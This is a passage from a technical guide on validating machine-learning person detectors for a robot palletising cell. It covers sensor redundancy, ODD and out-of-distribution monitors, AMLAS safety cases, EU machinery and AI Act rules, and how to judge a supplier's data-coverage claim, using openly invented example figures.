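Multiplying the average miss rates would give 0.1%, or one missed entry every 50 hours. The actual rate is about 1%, or one every five hours, and nearly all of these misses come from the shared blind spot. A third channel that used the same cameras and failed in the same light could not bring the rate below 1%, even if it worked perfectly in other conditions. A floor scanner that missed 10% of people regardless of light and clothing would cut it to about 0.1%. The team should therefore choose an additional channel by how well it performs where the others fail, even if its average performance is mediocre.

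Adding channels also adds false stops. Vu and colleagues suggest running several recognition methods and treating an object as human if any of them classifies it as one. If three methods each mistake 1% of AGVs for people, up to 3% of AGV trips would stop the arm.

### Restricting the conditions

The plant can also remove difficult conditions from the cell instead of adding them to the data. For example, it could keep the lights fully on, fit a blind at the loading door against low sun, require the same vest for everyone, and ban steam cleaning and very dusty work while the arm is running. Lighting and clothing would then have one value each, and dust or steam would have two. This would reduce the possible combinations of the twelve attributes from 16.8 million to about 524,000, and the pairs from 1,056 to 725.

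These numbers hold only if the restrictions are enforced. Lighting is easy to enforce, because a light sensor can stop the arm if a lamp fails. A rule requiring vests depends on people following it. If one entry in 100 involves someone without a vest, that is one every five hours. The rule may have increased the risk to that person, because a team that trusts it will leave other clothes out of its training data, and the detector will then be least reliable for a visitor who has not heard of the rule. It is safer to require vests but still train and test the detector on people without them.

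Physical barriers work better than rules in places that people rarely need to enter. Vu and colleagues allow for cages around areas that the sensors cannot observe well, and suggest a layout that leads people away from such areas. In the invented test of the palletising cell, people crouching in poor light, usually to clear a jam, accounted for four of the six expected misses per 1,000 hours. A gate in front of the jam-prone part of the conveyor could cut power to the arm when anyone opens it. If every such entry went through the gate, expected misses would fall to two per 1,000 hours. The gate would reduce misses more than a long campaign of recording people in the dark, but the remaining rate would still be 200 times the limit for level b.

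Restrictions have drawbacks too. Workers may prop open a gate they have to use 20 times a shift, and a plant that often works in steam would lose too much production if it banned such work. Kurzidem and colleagues accept that a team may have to renegotiate a safety requirement if no suitable remedy exists. For the palletising cell, this could mean giving up the plan for people and AGVs to share an entrance.

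### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

A restriction protects people only while it holds, so the cell needs a monitor to check it. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such a monitor at DLR. A drone stands in for a landing air taxi, and a learned detector looks for people below it. The monitor uses separate sensors to check whether the drone is within its operational design domain, which allows altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera tilts up to 10 degrees. It also checks whether the drone is inside a permitted part of an airfield, where the background is uniform.

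They made 12 flights, most of them over mannequins and some deliberately outside the ODD, and labelled 587 of the images.

| | All flights | Within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mannequins found | 51% | 87% |
| Share of detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |

Discarding images from outside the ODD made the remaining results more trustworthy. But the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins within the ODD, and a monitor that checks only whether conditions are within the ODD cannot flag those misses. The size of the improvement also depends on how far outside the ODD the test flights went. One was at 80 metres, and two had the camera tilted by 45 degrees. Torens and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the monitor and had not yet connected it to the autopilot.

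A second monitor checked for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning images unlike the training data. It measured brightness, saturation, entropy (here, how varied the grey levels are) and the share of pixels at sharp edges. The researchers imitated a faulty lens by covering the camera with three layers of transparent tape. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so a simple threshold would separate the two. A slightly smeared lens in the palletising cell would be harder to detect.

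An image can also be normal on each measure but unusual in combination, for instance very bright with few edges. Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance to account for this:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

where $x$ contains the image's measurements, $\mu$ contains their averages in the training data and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. The monitor rejects an image if the distance is too large. A stricter limit removes more bad images but also leaves the system without a usable detector more often.

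Measures of the whole image, such as brightness or entropy, are unlikely to reveal that a person looks different from those in the training data. Someone who takes up 50 by 100 pixels covers half a percent of a one-megapixel image, so wearing a hooded coverall would barely change either measure.

Other monitors learn to predict when a detector will fail. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* compared five on street images, using attributes such as weather, time of day and contrast. One of the five raised alarms at random. The table shows how each handled cases where the detector missed a car and this could have led to a collision. The shares in the middle column are calculated from the study's published rates.

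| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Images with a needless alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 43% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

The neural network caught the most misses, but a random monitor that raised an alarm on 77% of images would also catch about 77% of them. The researchers' own proposal, the fuzzy-rule monitor, rarely interrupted the system but prevented none of the dangerous misses, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it increased safety more. They argue that little danger remained because they had already excluded the worst conditions from the ODD. The rates imply only about 13 dangerous misses, too few to rank the monitors reliably. The fuzzy rules seem more useful during development, since an engineer can read from them which conditions to exclude.

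Newer monitors, such as the one Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2026, use the detector's internal features. A buyer should still ask what share of misses each one catches and how often it raises a needless alarm, and compare the answers with those for random alarms at the same rate. Alarms on even 3% of frames would be frequent in the palletising cell. At ten frames per second, they would occur about every three seconds if evenly spread.

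The effect of an alarm therefore matters as much as its frequency. If the cell has a floor scanner, the monitor can switch the cell to it, so that the arm stops for any object until conditions return to normal. A false alarm then loses only some of the time that the learned detector would have saved. The cell should wait before switching back, to avoid rapid switching between the two modes, a risk that Torens and colleagues point out.

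### Why a detector's own confidence is a poor monitor

A detector's own confidence score can be used as a monitor without additional equipment. A shared-workspace system in University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, for example, combines a learned detector with "confidence quantification" to decide what is safe. But the score comes from the same training as the detection, so it may not be low in conditions missing from the training data. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* notes that changing conditions can produce both overconfident errors and underconfident correct answers.

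The problem is worse for misses than for false alarms. A detector that mistakes a carton for a person produces a box with a score, which another program can examine. When it misses a person, it has usually treated that part of the image as background, as it correctly does with most of the floor, so there is no box to examine. In the glovebox experiment, the models' uncertainty did not rise on the bare hands that they handled worst. A robot can still slow its arm when confidence is low, but high confidence does not show that it is safe to continue.

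### After installation

The first step in the routine after installation is to record what happens. Under the European aviation guidance that Torens and colleagues apply, developers should record the operating data needed to explain afterwards how an AI-based system behaved. For the palletising cell, the log should include images from just before and after each stop, the state of every sensor, the light level and the model version.

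If a scanner protects people, each entry it registers but the learned detector misses is a near miss. At a miss rate of 2%, the cell would have nine or ten a day. Someone should review each one, identify the condition in which it occurred, and add that condition to the ODD if it is missing.

The weekly total can also reveal a change that nobody reported. At that rate, about 67 misses a week would be normal, with a standard deviation of about 8 if the entries are independent. More than 91 misses in a week would be very unlikely to happen by chance, so the team should then look for a cause, such as a dirty lens.

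The team needs to hear about planned changes before they happen. The purchasing department should not be able to order new overalls or pallet film without telling the person responsible for the cell. Vu and colleagues observe that changing the workspace normally means redoing the whole safety-zone design for a 3D sensor system. The table shows a workable minimum.

| Change | Check again | Test before normal operation |
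|---|---|---|
| New workwear | The 44 pairs that include the new garment | Staged entries in the garment, under all permitted lighting |
| New product or packaging | Backgrounds, carried objects and occlusion | People beside and behind the new loads; false stops |
| Moved conveyor or camera | Distances, hidden areas and safety zones | Every approach to the arm, including crouching |
| New lamps | Light levels, shadows and flicker | The balanced test set, recorded again in part |
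| New version of the model | Threshold, monitors and list of weak slices | All slices, then the whole safety function |

Some changes are accidental, such as a forklift knocking a camera out of position. The patent describes continuously checking how well the sensors' measurements fit a stored model of the cell, and stopping the machine if the fit becomes too poor. It also mentions tests at start-up or at shift changes. A worker could walk a marked route at the start of each shift and confirm that every channel responds. This would reveal a failed camera, but it would not test the system in conditions that the worker does not act out.

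Each model update needs the same full retest as a repair. The new version can first run beside the old one on live images without controlling the arm, so the team can compare them on the same entries. A monitor that has learned to predict the old model's errors may be wrong about the new model's, so *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* calls for monitors that take retraining into account. The supplier should not be able to install an update remotely while the cell is running. The plant should keep the previous version, with its thresholds and monitor settings, in case it has to revert.

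## Judging a coverage claim against standards and law

Suppose that, after months of recording and testing, the supplier of the palletising detector claims that its data cover 98 per cent of conditions, and an assessor has to judge that claim. EU law sets no minimum figure for data coverage, and the standards an engineer would consult do not seem to set one either. Both still help establish who has to check the claim and what evidence the supplier should have ready.

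### What EU law requires of the data

The EU's most direct rule on data is Article 10 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. As adopted in 2024, it covers the training, validation and test data of "high-risk" AI systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. They must also suit the setting where people will use the system. For the palletising cell, that would include the night shift, the loading door and the cleaners' coveralls. Developers must identify gaps in the data and work out how to deal with them. However, Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently" and gives no method for counting conditions.

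Since 27 July 2026, Article 10 of the AI Act has not applied directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I to avoid overlaps with the Machinery Regulation. Only the high-risk classification rule and a few other articles apply to products in Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

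The AI Act's data rules will return through the Machinery Regulation, to which the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including Article 10, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until the Commission adopts the new requirements, nobody can check a dataset against their wording.

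| Date | What governs a learned detector in new machinery |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The older Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| By 2 August 2028 | The Machinery Regulation with the added requirements for high-risk AI |

The new regulation could thus apply for about 18 months without specific rules on training data. A supplier that advertises in 2027 that its data "comply with Article 10" may have prepared sensibly, but that article will not yet apply to machinery then.

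### Whether a frozen detector is "self-evolving"

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), software can count as a safety component if a firm sells it separately to perform a safety function. The regulation's first annex lists higher-risk products, and six categories in Part A need third-party assessment, according to the European Parliament's summary. One of them is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, confirms in draft minutes that manufacturers of Part A products must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products.

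Another Part A category covers machinery with such a system built in. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) limits notified bodies' assessment of this machinery to the embedded system. An assessor judging a coverage claim for the palletising detector still needs a description of the cell, even if the certificate covers only the detector, because the detector's misses depend on the lamps, the pallets and the height of the cameras. The sheets, dated May 2026, also entitle notified bodies to check compliance with the AI Act's data rules, but the Omnibus has since made that advice out of date.

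The palletising detector, like most learned detectors, stops learning before it is installed. It is unclear whether such a detector counts as self-evolving, because the regulation does not define the term. The certification company Intertek (2025) thinks a system trained before deployment can still count if its design lets it adapt its behaviour based on what it learned.

Parts of the regulation support the opposite reading, because they fit a system that keeps changing in use better than a frozen one. One passage, which IBF Solutions quotes, concerns hazards from the "intended evolution" of the behaviour during the machine's life, and another mentions a "learning phase" of the machinery itself. But the reasons for putting a category in Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risk. Both apply to frozen detectors too, so a manufacturer would be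 prudent to plan for a notified body.

Official guidance may settle the matter in practice, although it will not be legally binding. In November 2026, IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported that the Expert Group had approved four chapters of the Commission's guide. The chapter on AI safety functions was not among them, because its editors had not fully agreed on a draft.

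The answer also affects whether the AI Act's data requirements apply. Under Article 6(1) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, a safety component is high-risk only if the law requires a third-party assessment. If frozen detectors fall outside Part A and no other rule requires one, the high-risk requirements due by August 2028 might not apply to them.

The plant can avoid the question for some detectors. The Omnibus changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, and its preamble excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance. If a floor scanner protects people and the learned detector only helps the arm pause smoothly for AGVs, the detector probably falls outside the definition. The definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, such as a detector that can cancel the scanner's stop.

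The Machinery Regulation's existing rules on control systems mostly concern how a system behaves, not what a dataset contains. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment, and the machine must be able to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. A self-evolving system must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer or user keeps this data for a year.

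Those records would be a good way to find conditions missing from the palletising data, but the regulation provides for keeping them "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks. A plant that wants such records for retraining should probably keep a separate log and get the workers' agreement for it separately.

### What the standards add

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but some have legal weight in the EU. If the Commission cites a "harmonised" standard in the Official Journal, a product that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Manufacturers who fully apply such standards can also do without assessment by a notified body for products in Part B of the machinery annex, but not for those in Part A. Until the Commission cites standards for AI in machinery, the Omnibus lets manufacturers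 rely on those written for the AI Act.

| Document | Status | What an assessor can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Standard for industrial robots and robot cells | Safety requirements for the robot and its installation |
| IEC TS 62998-1 | Technical specification for sensors that protect people | Requirements for the sensing function, including its performance |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Technical report on functional safety and AI | Descriptions of risk factors and methods, but no requirements |
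| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Technical specification in preparation | A future set of requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Specification for AI in road vehicles | A development cycle that includes data |

Kurzidem and colleagues used the first two for their robot cell, taking the performance level for the learned component from IEC TS 62998-1. They found that the general machinery standards mostly apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software, and give little guidance on suitable models, metrics or remedies for errors. These documents specify how reliable the stop has to be, but not how many examples of crouching people the dataset needs.

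*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024) distinguishes three arrangements that are easy to confuse in a coverage claim. AI can perform the safety function, as when the learned detector stops the arm. A conventional safety function can protect people from AI-controlled equipment, as when a floor scanner stops the arm. Engineers can also use AI as a development tool, for example to sort a detector's errors into slices. A gap in the data is most dangerous in the first arrangement, so a supplier should state which arrangement its 98 per cent figure refers to.

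ISO/IEC TS 22440 adopts the same three arrangements and, according to BSI's description, will give specific details on machine learning. Its first part is titled "Requirements", which would make it much more useful to an assessor than a report. But the third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. If a supplier claims to comply with TS 22440, the assessor should ask which part the claim refers to and the date of the draft.

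Kurzidem and colleagues borrowed ISO/PAS 8800 because only the car industry had written specific standards for AI in safety-critical uses. They took from it a five-step cycle in which the team sets safety requirements, specifies and collects data, chooses and designs the model, evaluates it, and deals with its weaknesses. The team repeats the cycle until it has enough evidence for a safety argument, and keeps checking that argument after installation. The cycle has no fixed pass mark for the assessor to apply, and Kurzidem and colleagues think it is impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the model in advance.

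A similar gap exists in the older car standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough. Sahu and Carlan write that it requires datasets to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. They add that there is no generally accepted definition of adequate test data for machine learning. Both documents concern road vehicles, so following them does not create a presumption that a robot cell meets machinery law.

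### AMLAS and the safety case

Without a pass mark, the supplier has to argue that its evidence is enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for the part of the case about a learned component.

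*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the six stages of AMLAS. The team sets the scope, derives safety requirements for the learned component, prepares the data, trains the model, verifies it, and integrates it into the whole system. Every stage after the first ends with its own argument. What AMLAS calls "verification data" is closest to test data and must not influence training in any way.

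In the data stage, the team writes requirements for four properties. The examples below are invented, as are all the figures for the cell.

| Property | Meaning | Example for the palletising cell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the intended use | All images come from ceiling cameras at the installed height and angle |
| Completeness | The data include the full range of conditions | Every dangerous pair of attribute values appears in at least 20 entries |
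| Accuracy | Labels and measurements are correct | A lone forearm behind a pallet has a box |
| Balance | Each condition has a suitable amount of data | Crouching people make up at least 10% of the training images |

A dataset can lack relevance despite a high coverage score. If the team had taken all its images at eye level, the images could contain every pair of the twelve attributes and still show people from the wrong angle. Balance, unlike representativeness, does not require the data to match the proportions found in the workplace.

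The safety case then links each property to a claim about the robot. For people crouching in poor light, the chain could look like this:

1. The arm stops before it can hit a person who is crouching in poor light.
2. To achieve this, the detector may miss no more than a stated share of such entries.
3. The test data contain enough varied, correctly labelled examples to measure that share.
4. The evidence is a list of 500 entries, with the people, days, label checks and misses.

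An assessor can test each link separately. If only three people produced the 500 entries, the list does not support the claim that the examples are varied, even if the detector missed nobody. If the examples are good but the detector missed ten people, the data claim still holds, but the detector claim may fail. AMLAS lays out such chains in diagrams, which makes missing evidence easy to spot. An assessor must still judge whether the evidence is enough. Borg and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this an open question for learned perception in cars and rejects accuracy scores as a sufficient answer.

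### SMIRK, a published safety case

Complete safety cases for learned detectors are rarely public. Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with a learned component, and published both the software and the safety case for that component. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its creators. SMIRK runs only in a simulator and has a deliberately minimal ODD, but the safety case is still large because AMLAS requires 34 items of evidence. A factory cell with twelve attributes would presumably need much more work.

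"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" tested the braking as well as the detector, because many safety violations do not show up when a model is tested only on stored images. Its conclusion that SMIRK is safe applies to the simulated world used in the tests.

The simulator supplied labelled images easily, but Borg and colleagues found that it particularly limits the validity of negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. The palletising detector, for example, might never raise a false alarm on simulated AGVs but still stop the arm for a coat hanging on a real AGV, if nobody had modelled the coat.

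They also found the evaluation of object detectors so unintuitive that a project team needs internal training in it. The required overlap between the detector's box and the annotator's often causes confusion. Suppose a worker stands behind a carton, and the detector boxes only the head and shoulders while the annotator's box also includes the worker's arms. If the overlap is 40% and the test requires 50%, the detection counts as a miss, even though the robot arm would have stopped. An assessor who compares two suppliers' miss rates should first check that both used the same overlap rule.

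The third lesson concerns the fitness function, the formula that ranks candidate models. Borg and colleagues warn that it contains essential trade-off decisions that the team must agree on. Suppose one palletising model misses 1% of the people who enter and causes six needless stops an hour, while another misses 2% and causes one. At 20 entries an hour, the first model misses 0.2 people an hour and the second 0.4. The first ranks higher only if the formula penalises one miss more than 25 needless stops. A developer may have chosen that number quickly, so the safety case should record it and the reasons for it.

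### Reviewing a claim of 98 per cent

The assessor of the palletising cell can now return to the supplier's sentence. The same percentage can describe very different things.

| What the supplier counted | What 98% means | What could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Single attribute values | 47 of 48 | Everyone who is lying down |
| Pairs of values | 1,035 of 1,056 | 21 pairs, perhaps all in emergency lighting |
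| Entries | 98 in 100 are of a recorded type | One entry every two and a half hours |
| Images | 98 in 100 show conditions in the ODD | Unknown, since this does not measure coverage |

When the data lack one value, they also lack the 44 pairs that include it, so data that cover 98% of values can cover at most 96% of pairs. The assessor therefore first asks which conditions the supplier counted, and then asks four more questions. The table shows how two suppliers might answer.

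| Question | Answer that fails | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Which conditions? | "All normal working conditions" | 1,009 of 1,030 possible pairs, with lists of the 21 missing pairs and of the 26 excluded as impossible |
| Who listed them? | The developers, from their own recordings | Workers, technicians and cleaners from every shift, followed by 3,000 logged entries without a new type |
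| How are they weighted? | "Every image counts the same" | Pairs count equally; none of the missing ones is on the list of dangerous pairs, and they occurred in 3 of the 3,000 entries |
| What are the misses by slice? | "0.5% overall" | A table with the number of entries in each slice, including 10 misses in 500 entries by people crouching in poor light |
| What happens outside the covered conditions? | "The detector's confidence drops and the arm slows" | A floor scanner stops the arm for any object, and the detector cannot override it |

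The first supplier checked its data against its own recordings, reported an average instead of results for each slice, and relied on the detector's confidence as a monitor. Its claim would not support a safety function even if read generously. If the 98% refers to entries, and the detector misses no one in those and only one person in 1,000 in the rest, it would still miss 0.0004 entries an hour, 40 times the limit for performance level b.

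The second supplier passes despite reporting worse results, because its answer names what is missing and the assessor can check it. If the assessor opens the images for 60 randomly chosen covered pairs and finds the right condition in all of them, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the supplier has wrongly counted fewer than about 5% of the covered pairs. Sahu and Carlan also expect many possible inputs to remain untested, and they want a separate mechanism to restrict the system's output in those cases; here the scanner provides the protection.

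The claim that passes is about data. If the detector's misses match those in the earlier test of the whole safety function, it would overlook about six people in 1,000 hours, which is 600 times the limit for level b. The assessor can still accept the cell because the scanner stops the arm for those six people.

The certificate or report should also state which versions of the ODD, the dataset and the model the figure applies to. When the plant orders a new kind of overall, the list grows by 44 pairs, and if all of them are possible, the same images cover 1,009 of 1,074 pairs, or 94%.
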